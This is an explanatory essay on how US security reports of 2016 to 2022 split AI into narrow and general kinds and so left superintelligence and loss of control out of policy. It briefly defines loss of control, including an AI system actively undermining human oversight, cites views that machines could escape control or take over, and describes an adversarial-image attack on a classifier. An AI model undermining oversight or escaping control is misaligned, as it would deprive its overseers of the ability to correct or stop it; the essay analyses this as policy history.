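# Narrow AI, General AI and the Exclusion of Superintelligence from Security Policy

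## What do "narrow" and "general" AI mean, and where do the terms come from?

From 2016 to 2022, writers on defense and security relied heavily on a distinction between narrow and general AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the distinction in typical terms. It describes the AI systems of the time as "narrow" in that "their expertise is confined to a single domain", whereas "hypothetical future 'general' AI systems" could apply expertise more broadly.

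Many reports of those years made the same distinction, added that general AI was decades away, and discussed only narrow AI. This left out superintelligence as well as general AI, along with the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. Whether that was reasonable depends a good deal on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and the terms have been used in several senses.

### The definitions

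Narrow AI is a system that does one task or works in one domain, such as recognising images or playing chess. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks a person can.

Researchers have not agreed on how many tasks a general AI must be able to do, or how well. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common meaning as matching or exceeding people on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". It also cites the definition in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Some definitions don't mention cognition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a paper that collects definitions, includes a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed OpenAI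 would have AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Other researchers grade generality by degree instead of setting a single threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people defining it differently.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, does not think the vagueness matters much in practice. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) points out that biologists have no crisp definition of life either, but they still study viruses. He adds that no real system has unlimited generality, including humans, who learn some things easily and others hardly at all. "General" therefore always means general enough by some standard, which writers should state but often don't.

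A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. In one definition from the 2025 collection, the gap is at least as wide as that between the most intelligent human and a mouse. By these definitions, an AGI could exist without being a superintelligence, but security writers do not always distinguish the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, begins its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)", as if the terms were synonyms.

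That is loose, but there is an argument for it. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than any person. A machine that matched people in every other domain would keep such advantages, so Goertzel expects it to be vastly superhuman in many respects as soon as it counts as general. If he is right, a report that leaves out general AI also leaves out most of the development that leads to superintelligence.

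Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. METR counts both a passive route, in which people gradually give up oversight, and an active one, in which the system undermines it. This definition doesn't mention how many tasks a system can do, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives an argument that connects the two. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much more of this ability will typically get its way. People can therefore expect to win such conflicts as long as they are the more capable party, but not against a system with much broader abilities than their own.

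### Where the words came from

"Weak" and "strong" AI are the oldest of the labels. The philosopher John Searle (1980) used them in *Minds, brains, and programs* for two claims about computers and minds, neither of which concerns how many tasks a machine can perform. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room.

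A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass in Chinese stories and then questions about them. The man has a book of rules, in English, which tells him what symbols to send back in response to what symbols. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. But he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. (Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the lot and would be none the wiser.)

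The program Searle had in mind, by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story never says so. The program was very narrow, yet according to Searle its admirers credited it with real understanding. If Searle is right, a machine could also do every job a human does and understand nothing, so whether a machine has a mind is a separate question from how broad its abilities are.

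The distinction based on breadth has a separate origin. In a 1991 interview that TechRadar has revisited, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil described systems that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used "narrow AI" for AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence" at least as well as people do. He called the opposite "strong AI", but he used Searle's term to mean AI that exceeds human intelligence, and the two meanings have confused readers ever since.

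Kurzweil used "narrow AI" to show people who thought AI had died in the 1980s how much of it was at work, not to play it down. His sampler of narrow AI opens with military and intelligence uses: image recognition that guides cruise missiles to a particular building, programs that plan supply chains around changing battlefield needs, and the armed Predator drone. Narrow AI was therefore a defense subject well before the reports of 2016 to 2022 made it the central one.

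The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than Kurzweil's book. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland. He prepared it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technique of building things molecule by molecule. Gubrud defined the term as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He added that the systems need not be "conscious", so his definition does not depend on the answer to Searle's question.

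Most of the paper concerns nanotechnology, but Gubrud argued that advanced AI could lead to much the same dangers without it. He reasoned that people set the pace of arms races, and that they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Once machines replace them, a country can have an arms industry and a military that run themselves and that leaders can order into action without delay or resistance. Rivals of roughly equal strength would then fear starting a build-up late. As the weapons piled up, forces in close contact at sea and in space would gain by striking first. Gubrud also reported the view that machines would inevitably escape human control. This frightened him, but the possibility that such a technology might be committed to warfare and divided against itself frightened him more.

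In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud also criticized official planning. His abstract contrasted the wars foreseen in American planning documents with technologies whose implications went "far beyond the Pentagon's current vision". He thought these technologies might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. Twenty years later, defense writers were using his term for a subject they excluded from their discussions.

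*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), reproduces the definition in quotation marks but omits the words "industrial or military", which reflect its origins. Its version describes systems usable in any phase of "operations". METR keeps the words and mentions that they come from international security.

The term "AGI" spread because Goertzel needed a title for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. He recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the book, which they were working on around 2002, was about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which he told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was too edgy because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and would later co-found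 DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but nobody had anything better. The book came out under that name, and a series of conferences followed from 2006. Goertzel learned only some years after choosing the title that Gubrud had used the term first. The record doesn't show that defense planners got it directly from Gubrud.

He had considered "strong AI" but rejected it, partly because Searle had already given the term a different meaning. Its natural opposite, "weak", also seemed a rude way to describe other people's work, especially when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, "is a rather strong chess player". "Narrow" avoids the insult because it describes the range of a system's abilities without implying how strong they are.

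The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, omits Gubrud's references to industry and war. It instead includes a degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers created it. This replaces Gubrud's test of which human jobs a machine could take over with a test of what it could do with something new.

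### How engineers built a narrow system

Goertzel therefore considers a system narrow if a human has to reprogram or reconfigure it to keep it working when the task or setting changes a little. Almost every AI system in use in the 2010s was narrow by this test because of how engineers built it.

CNAS gives the example of a program that tells apples from tomatoes. Writing out rules for this is hopeless, because both are round, red and shiny with a green stem on top. Supervised learning uses examples instead of rules. People gather many pictures and label each one "apple" or "tomato". ImageNet, the database that researchers used most for this kind of work, had over 14 million labelled images. Engineers then set up a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The pixels of a picture go in at one end. In the basic version that Kurzweil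 describes, each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes a signal on if the total is high enough, and an answer comes out at the other end. At first the strengths are random, so the answers are too. Training compares each answer with the label, then strengthens the connections that helped produce right answers and weakens those that led to wrong ones. After enough rounds, the network can sort pictures that were not used in training.

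The engineers end up with a network that is very good at one task, telling apples from tomatoes. Given a picture of a fire engine, it will still answer "apple" or "tomato", because those are the only answers it can give. If the engineers want it to find tanks, they need labelled pictures of tanks and another round of training, which may also erase its ability to tell the fruits apart. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

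By 2016, narrow systems that classify images were beating people on benchmark tests. But CNAS observed that a classifier that could name every object in a scene would generally struggle to give a coherent account of what was happening there. It could also be brittle, meaning it could fail suddenly when conditions differed from those in its training. This is a greater problem on a battlefield than in a board game, because conditions change much more and militaries have trouble collecting realistic examples of a war in advance.

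Older chess programs used no labelled examples, but they were just as narrow. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked by search. A chess program of this kind lists every legal move, works out the resulting positions, lists the opponent's replies to each, and continues as far ahead as time allows, abandoning lines that look hopeless. Then it picks the move with the best prospects. Searching a tree of possibilities is a general method, and Kurzweil describes programs that prove theorems in the same way, with axioms in place of moves. But a person has to supply the rules and some way of judging a position, and Deep Blue's were specific to chess, so it could not have played checkers without new programming.

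AlphaZero, which DeepMind released in December 2017, is harder to classify. It was a single learning algorithm that could master chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. It reached a superhuman level at chess in about four hours. But DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and the chess version could not play Go. So the method was fairly general, while each trained version was narrow. AlphaZero lacked transfer, the ability to use what it had learned on one task to do another. It learned each game from scratch, whereas a person who takes up shogi after years of chess has a head start.

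"Narrow" was a fair description of the systems that existed when security writers used the term, and people who worried about general AI used it too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* stated in 2018 that each AI of the day could achieve goals only within "a rather narrow domain". Goertzel wrote in 2023, when large language models had begun to complicate the matter, that until very recently no serious researcher had claimed that any system in practical use was more than narrow.

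The line between narrow and general AI was already less clear in research. After discussing AlphaZero, CNAS's primer describes a February 2018 result in which DeepMind trained one system to perform 30 different tasks in a simulated environment. The system learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, and for some pairs of tasks, learning one helped with the other.

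## Why did the White House and the Pentagon's advisers separate the two in 2016 and 2017?

Two documents brought the distinction into American government policy. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the Obama White House's view in October. JASON, a group of outside scientists, followed three months later with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Department of Defense. Both groups separated narrow from general AI mainly because they thought that the impressive recent successes were not progress toward general AI. JASON also found that nothing in the Pentagon's plans depended on general AI.

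### The White House report

A subcommittee that coordinated AI policy across the government wrote the White House report. Its members came from the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency, as well as civilian agencies such as the Department of Education. White House officials had held five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and collected 161 written responses.

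The National Science and Technology Council defined narrow AI by example, as AI that "addresses specific application areas" such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose behavior would appear at least as intelligent as a person's across "the full range of cognitive tasks". This definition covers only how the behavior appears, so it avoids Searle's question of whether the machine would really have a mind. A system that could do several hundred different tasks, some well and some badly, would fall in the wide gap between these definitions. The council had no term for such a system, and had little need for one in 2016.

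The council wrote that "a broad chasm seems to separate" existing narrow AI from the much harder problem of general AI. It based this partly on the field's history. Researchers had tried for many decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems, and had "made little headway". Progress had sped up in the late 1990s, when they concentrated on sub-problems instead.

The council gave the technical reason in the report's twelfth footnote. It described narrow AI as a set of separate problems, not a single technique. Engineers solve each problem with methods from a shared toolkit, plus some algorithms that work only for that problem. The problems are so varied, and each seemed to need so much work, that nobody could feasibly "generalize" one solution into intelligent behavior of every kind. For example, Deep Blue's search procedure did not help with distinguishing apples from tomatoes.

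The leaders of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence reasoned in the same way. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came out a month before the White House's and described each application as the product of years of specialized research. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) later explained that driving a car and folding laundry make very different demands on reasoning and, at the time, required very different algorithms. People can do both, so they expect a machine that does one to be able to do the other.

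This is a good argument against reading too much into a single success. A program that beats the world chess champion is not halfway to general AI. But the word "chasm" suggests more than the footnote shows, which is that engineers could not extend their existing solutions to broader problems. That doesn't rule out a method that covers many problems from the start.

Two pages later, the council itself called machine learning "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems", as long as there are data about them. The toolkit was already shrinking. JASON observed that most applications in image classification, speech recognition and language understanding now used deep neural networks, which have many layers. It also described how DeepMind had applied one learning algorithm to 43 Atari video games. Given only the pixels on the screen, the joystick's moves and the goal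 of maximizing the score, the program did better than people on about half of the games. DeepMind had to train a network for each game, as it later did with AlphaZero, but it used the same method for all of them.

Transfer was also less remote than the White House report implied. Researchers had told officials that success at it might be a sign that general AI was approaching, and JASON described a modest version as standard practice in computer vision. Engineers take a network trained on ImageNet, freeze the layers that detect visual features, and retrain only the last few layers on a small set of new pictures. This works because the features are useful for almost any kind of picture. The method is far from translating Spanish or planning a battle, but it means that engineers no longer built every application from nothing.

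The footnote was therefore right about trained systems in 2016, but what it said about methods was going out of date. The council had worded the footnote carefully as an observation, saying that the chasm "seems" to exist and that the need for separate methods was "apparent". It was less careful when it cited a consensus of private-sector experts and predicted that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Past failures show that the problem was hard with the methods people had tried, but they don't show how long a better method would take to arrive, so the prediction needed separate evidence. The council also had other reasons for concluding that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

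### What the Pentagon asked for

JASON is an independent group of scientists, most of them academics, that has advised the US government on defense and other technical questions since 1960. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government, runs JASON's office. For the AI study, the members heard only unclassified briefings, largely from university researchers, in June and July 2016. Nobody told them about AI systems the Pentagon was developing itself.

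The office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which had commissioned the study, was interested in general AI. One of its officials gave the opening briefing, entitled "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence". The office gave its reasons in the statement of work, the document that sets out what a client wants. Self-driving cars, planetary probes and robot vacuum cleaners work reasonably well in "highly structured, well-specified narrow domains". They cope badly with "unstructured, open-world, uncertain environments", which are critically important to the Pentagon. This weakness, known as brittleness, is worse in war because the enemy tries to make the machines fail. To build machines that could handle such conditions, the office wrote, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence".

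The Pentagon's researchers saw narrowness as a defect that general AI would fix. Later defense reports that left out general AI omitted what the researchers' office had asked for.

The statement of work also contained specific questions, which JASON answered in an appendix. One was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge of many kinds. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It said that progress had been enormous and had many applications, but that it "continues to advance in a domain specific manner". Another question was whether researchers could now create elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in large, uncertain, open domains. JASON replied that deep learning did work in some open domains, most notably for self-driving cars in cities, but not because researchers had created any such elements.

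The Pentagon had assumed that open environments would require general AI, but JASON reported that narrow methods were already making progress in them. This weakened the case for funding general AI. It also meant that "narrow" systems could do a growing range of things.

The office also asked whether scientists understood social cognition well enough to design machines that users would trust, and JASON answered no. Finally, it asked whether people could trust intelligent agents to perform correctly, and whether engineers could verify that the agents would do what they were supposed to. JASON replied that the methods for verifying this were "at present, immature".

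JASON gave an example of the problem. A neural network correctly identified a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then calculated which changes to the pixels would push the network most directly toward the answer "gibbon", and added those changes very faintly. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

JASON explained this with geometry. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with three million dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like random noise, and the pictures of animals lie in thin, tangled slices of it. A network has to draw boundaries between the pictures of pandas and those of gibbons, and it will always misclassify some pockets of the space. Nobody can find all of these pockets by inspecting the network's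 millions or billions of learned values. JASON thought that a business might be able to tolerate such mistakes but the military probably could not.

It therefore agreed with the Pentagon about the problem but recommended a different solution. It wanted the Pentagon to support a discipline of "AI engineering", much as software development had grown from a craft into a profession with established ways to build and maintain large programs. Engineers could also place a neural network within a larger system whose more predictable parts supervise it. Spending on AGI "should be modest", since it was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". It considered systems that help people do their jobs better more promising.

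This is sensible advice about a research budget, because the Pentagon had brittle systems to fix and nobody could give it general AI. But JASON had not shown that engineering would make those systems reliable. It warned that the nature of deep neural networks might make reliability "intrinsically difficult" to achieve.

The Pentagon's strategy was another reason to concentrate on narrow AI. Under its Third Offset Strategy, the Defense Department hoped to use technology to gain an advantage over rivals of similar strength. The strategy included learning systems that react faster than people, closer cooperation between soldiers and machines, and autonomous weapons that could operate under cyber and electronic attack. AI would help with all of these, and JASON found that none depended on advances in AGI. JASON still called AGI's importance to the military self-evident "if it were to advance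 significantly".

### "At best uninformed"

JASON was blunter about the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival, writing that such claims "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It was referring to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat".

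JASON objected mainly that these fears came from predictions about AGI, a small part of AI that drew more public attention than its size or success justified. The fastest-moving research was going in other directions, and JASON wrote that the recent breakthroughs "may impact AGI only modestly".

The objection depends on what "AGI" refers to. The White House had defined general AI as a system, while JASON defined AGI as a research area, small "as measured by numbers of researchers or total funding", whose members try to build machines that can do any task a human might do. But people outside that area could also build a general system, for example while working on language or vision, and the number of researchers who use the label "AGI" doesn't measure how likely that is. JASON's own history of AI also shows that the size of a field is a poor guide to its future. Neural networks had long been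 "a backwater of AI" before their "broad and unforeseen successes" after 2010.

For support, JASON quoted the Stanford project, AI100, which plans to assess the field every five years for at least a century. Its first panel, made up of 17 members, most of them AI researchers, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel said that nobody had developed a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to "in the near future". The panel's statement includes no separate argument for that prediction.

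The quotation doesn't show, as JASON wanted it to, that talk of a threat was uninformed, because the panel denied only that the threat was imminent. Hawking warned about "full" AI, which did not exist, and he did not say it soon would, so his warning is compatible with the panel's statement.

In an article reposted by the website gotcha!, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether its outlook was too rosy. In the same article, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the panel's claim that superhuman robots were probably not even possible controversial, and said that some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic about the technology. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads, records that he and Allan Dafoe published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential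 Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2016. Russell had briefed JASON that July on the prospects for general intelligence. JASON was free to disagree with him, but he was well informed, and it cited no survey to show what most computer scientists thought.

The panel's task was also narrow. It was to describe how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030, and the panel left out military applications. Grosz, who chaired the project's standing committee, and Stone, who chaired the panel, recall that the report concentrated on specialized AI because general intelligence was "much further from realization". They describe general-purpose AI as "science fiction". The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. It also worried that misunderstandings about AI could turn people against useful technology and lead to bad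 regulation. These choices were reasonable for a report on city life, but they make its statement about threats to humankind weak evidence for a defense study, because the panel had set aside most of that subject before it began.

The three documents were also not independent of each other, so the view they largely share should not count as three separate assessments. The White House report cites AI100's report, which JASON also quotes at length. Grosz and Stone credit the AI100 report with helping to shape the White House's workshops and the reports that came out of them, although the last workshop was in July 2016 and the AI100 report did not appear until September.

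JASON had traced the public alarm in part to an open letter, which the Pentagon's last question also refers to. JASON wrote that the letter recognized the benefits of AI but "cautioned against dire consequences". The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is much milder than that description. It recommends research on avoiding "potential pitfalls" and on making sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and it doesn't mention extinction. Hawking and Musk signed it, but so did Russell and two other researchers who briefed JASON, Tom Dietterich and Peter Norvig. At least four members of the AI100 panel also signed: Erik Brynjolfsson, Oren Etzioni, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes.

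A person can consistently believe that AI poses no imminent threat and that researchers should start working out how to keep it under control. JASON came close to this position when it answered that verification was immature and that the Pentagon should help improve it. On what to do next, JASON was much closer to the letter than the phrase "at best uninformed" suggests.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

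JASON thought the Pentagon's own vocabulary might be adding to the public's confusion. Several weapons and vehicles already had some autonomy. The Navy's X-47B, an unmanned aircraft the size of a strike fighter, could land on a carrier and refuel in the air. A Samsung robot sentry, designed for the Korean demilitarized zone, could ask a person for a password and open fire if it did not recognize the answer. In such machines, "autonomy" means following rules, possibly complicated ones, in response to sensor readings, and JASON compared it to the word "automatic". But "autonomy" can also mean "freedom of will or action", which people have and an AGI would have, since it could set its own goals. JASON considered the existing weapons "not even a small step" toward that second kind of autonomy.

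The distinction is useful, since a sentry that shoots people for giving the wrong password is alarming even if it has no goals of its own. However, JASON defines general AI by the number of tasks it can do in most of its report, and by where its goals come from in the passage on autonomy. These criteria are different, because a machine might be able to do every task a person can and still act only on instructions.

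Some systems fit neither meaning well. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari results, people set the goal by choosing the score, but the program works out for itself what rules to follow to raise it. The National Science and Technology Council's definition suits this case better because it allows for degrees. It treated autonomy as the ability to operate and adapt to changing circumstances "with reduced or without human control".

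JASON's argument therefore does not rule out loss of control. People could lose control of a system that chose its own goal, but also of one whose goal they specified badly. The second could happen even if no weapon sets its own goals.

### The moving boundary

One of JASON's findings makes the distinction less secure. JASON wrote that AI successes keep shifting the boundary between existing AI and "hoped-for AGI", and will continue to do so.

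The best example is Go. After Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, a New York Times article said the same approach would fail at Go, which required distinctively human intuition. The article said that a computer beating a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol without the general intelligence that people had thought the game required. JASON looked at how it had won and found neural networks, reinforcement learning and a great deal of search, but no breakthrough in general machine cognition.

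The AI100 panel described a similar pattern, the "AI effect", at the boundary between AI and ordinary software. Once people get used to a technology, they stop thinking of it as AI. As soon as Deep Blue won, commentators dismissed it as "brute force".

One explanation is that people are bad at guessing which tasks need general intelligence. Go was a poor test of it, so winning at Go is weak evidence that a machine has it. JASON held this view, and it is convincing for chess and Go.

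Another possible explanation is that observers decide a task was narrow whenever a machine manages it. General AI would then consist of whatever machines cannot do yet, so it would seem to make no progress however capable they became. JASON reported "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. If it classified tasks this way, it would have reported the same thing whether or not AI was becoming more general.

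JASON had doubts about the division between narrow and general AI. In computer vision, it saw "no clear, bright line" between what machines could already do and what people thought still required general intelligence, and it allowed that deep learning, with enough data, might one day do the latter too. The AI100 panel went further and placed calculators, thermostats, Go programs and human brains on a single spectrum, where they differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" but not in kind. That view is hard to reconcile with the chasm the White House described. If generality is a matter of degree, narrow systems can approach general AI gradually, and it may not be obvious when they reach it.

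In the same finding, JASON concluded that AGI was "at most a small part" of what made AI relevant to the Defense Department. If the boundary between narrow and general AI moves, a conclusion like this needs periodic review. JASON's wording allowed for that, since it said only that AGI was "not currently" advancing rapidly, but its recommendations did less to provide for it. JASON recommended that the Pentagon track the "most dynamic and rapidly advancing areas of AI", which by its own account did not include AGI.

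## How did defense strategies and think-tank reports repeat the line?

JASON used the distinction while advising the Pentagon on a research budget. Over the next few years, it became a common way to begin American reports on AI and security, even when their subject was quite different. One of the plainest versions is in the November 2020 update of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members of Congress, first published the report in 2018.

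The Congressional Research Service described narrow AI as algorithms that address "specific problem sets like game playing, image recognition, and navigation" and wrote, "All current AI systems fall into the Narrow AI category." It gave one sentence to general AI, which it defined as human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, saying experts generally agreed that it was "many decades" away. The next sentence begins with "Nevertheless" and turns to investment. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI, including autonomy, had grown from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021. Later chapters cover uses such as logistics, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. The questions for Congress include procurement, oversight and competition with other countries, and none of the report's headings mentions general AI or loss of control.

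Of seven longer works on AI and defense from 2017 to 2020, four call existing AI narrow and build their analysis on that. Two do not rely on the distinction, because one defines AI very broadly and the other declines to define it. The seventh, the Dutch report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), uses the same categories to argue that defense planners should start thinking about superintelligence. Seven works are too few to show how common the practice was across the field, and the other six are all American, so they are a poor guide to what allied governments wrote. However, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs judged at the time that most of the literature was about narrow AI that helps current forces do essentially their current tasks.

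### Different reasons for the same scope

The four works that relied on the distinction did not all draw it in the same way. In its 2018 primer, CNAS used an ordinary morning to explain what machines lacked. A person makes coffee, takes a phone call from work, then puts a toddler's shoes on and gets her into the car. CNAS said machines did not have the general-purpose reasoning for this, "at least for now".

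CNAS also reported results showing that narrow systems differed in how well they could apply what they had learned to new tasks. Besides DeepMind's system that learned 30 tasks, it described a Google program trained to translate from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish. The program could then translate from Portuguese to Spanish without having seen any examples of that pair. Both systems were still narrow by the usual definitions, since DeepMind's worked only in a simulated environment and Google's only translated. But both showed some transfer, which AlphaZero lacked. The Congressional Research Service was right by its own definition to put "all current AI systems" in one category, but this gave Congress no way to notice whether those systems were becoming broader.

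The political scientist Michael Horowitz made the most explicit statement of scope. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) placed AI systems on a continuum. At one end was AlphaGo, a Go-playing system with "no prospect of doing anything beyond that task". At the other was a superintelligent general AI. Horowitz cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that such a system might take over the world and eliminate humans as an "inadvertent consequence of its programming". In between he put "transformative AI", which can go beyond a narrow task but is not superintelligent. Although he named this middle category, which the White House report had not, he went on to discuss only the narrow end of the continuum.

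Horowitz limited his scope to narrow AI for two reasons. Narrow applications were the ones most likely to affect militaries "over the next two decades", and experts disagreed about whether a general AI that outpaces people would arrive fairly soon or was "still hundreds of years away". The Congressional Research Service reported general agreement where Horowitz reported disagreement, but both chose the same scope. Horowitz's first reason is stronger, because disagreement that wide could just as well justify considering both possibilities.

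The restriction also suited Horowitz's method. He wanted to apply what historians and political scientists had learned from military innovation, that a technology's effect depends mostly on how organizations use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz argued that AI is an "enabler" like electricity or the combustion engine. It is a general-purpose technology even if each system is narrow, because the same kind of image recognition can tag vacation photos or search drone video. The comparison works as long as people decide what to do with the technology. It would work much less well for a system that people could not control, so leaving such systems out limited Horowitz to cases his theory could explain.

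The CNAS commentary *The United States Can Be a World Leader in AI. Here's How* (2017) gives a much shorter version. It calls AGI "still far off" and turns in the next sentence to narrow AIs, which "are proliferating". It defines AGI as machines that could perform the full range of intellectual tasks "better than humans", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence and leaves no name for a machine that performs them about as well as people do.

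### Killer robots and overconfident generals

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote in his preface to the CNAS primer that science fiction had shaped the public's reaction to AI for decades. In *Metropolis* (1927), a scientist builds a robot that gains power over a city. Since then, Work wrote, fiction had mainly raised fears that intelligent machines would enslave people, as in *The Matrix*, or kill them, as in *The Terminator*. He wanted to balance these outcomes with more positive ones, such as advances in medicine and safer cars. The primer then describes AI in less frightening terms, as a way to build "special-purpose machines".

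Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Themes, Issues, and Narratives*, also took his example of AGI from a film, choosing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wrote the paper for CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy and is separate from CNAS. He wrote that true AGI was "at best, decades off" and might never arrive, but that people often mistook existing narrow systems for it.

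The people Ilachinski had in mind included senior officers. He had been at a meeting where two academics told military leaders that they could easily apply something like Pluribus to military operations. Pluribus is a program that beat five professional poker players in 2019. To use such a program for a real operation, planners would need suitable data and a detailed enough model of the operation to train it on. Poker resembles war in that players bluff and cannot see each other's cards, but it doesn't provide that data or that model.

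He gave other examples of success in one domain that did not carry over to another. After IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company set up nearly 50 research partnerships to adapt it to medicine. By 2020 most had produced nothing commercially viable, and Watson's cancer product had reportedly recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments. The Navy had its own embarrassing precedent in the perceptron, an early neural network. In 1958 the *New York Times* described it as the embryo of a machine that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

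These are good reasons to tell officials that the systems on offer are narrow, but they concern people who overestimate existing machines and have little bearing on what later machines might do. Ilachinski had reasons to be less certain about later machines than he sounded. He wrote that before AlphaGo beat a highly ranked Go player, most experts had thought a program would need another 15 to 20 years to do so. He described progress in AI as "accelerating exponentially", but he also warned that deep learning might already have entered an era of diminishing returns. Someone with those doubts about the direction of the field could reasonably say that AGI might be decades away, but would find it harder to justify adding "at best".

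### Brittleness and control

The distinction was most useful as a warning about brittleness, which was why CNAS called narrowness "a significant limitation". Ilachinski gave the example of Go programs that play at a superhuman level but play badly if someone adds a single row or column to the board. Outside the laboratory, such brittleness can kill people. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky and crashed into it, killing the driver.

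Ilachinski recommended that militaries use AI for narrow tasks where it had already outperformed people and data was plentiful, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. He thought that even a promise of "AI-driven decision aids" on the battlefield deserved strong skepticism. JASON had also worried that narrow systems are brittle, which is important to know even if a reader learns nothing else.

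Attention to brittleness also affected how these writers treated control. The Congressional Research Service reproduced the Pentagon's definition of a human-supervised autonomous weapon, which lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the weapon does unacceptable damage. Ilachinski warned that AI systems have "emergent behaviors that cannot be anticipated", with possibly catastrophic consequences in battle. These works did discuss machines that do things people don't want, but they had in mind machines that make mistakes. The safeguard in a human-supervised weapon is a person who notices the mistake in time and stops it, and that person becomes less dependable as a safeguard if the machine understands the situation better than they do.

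### Definitions that made the distinction unnecessary

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Allen (2020) quoted and defended this definition in *Understanding AI Technology*, a guide for managers and officers without technical training. Greg Allen was chief of strategy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's central office for AI.

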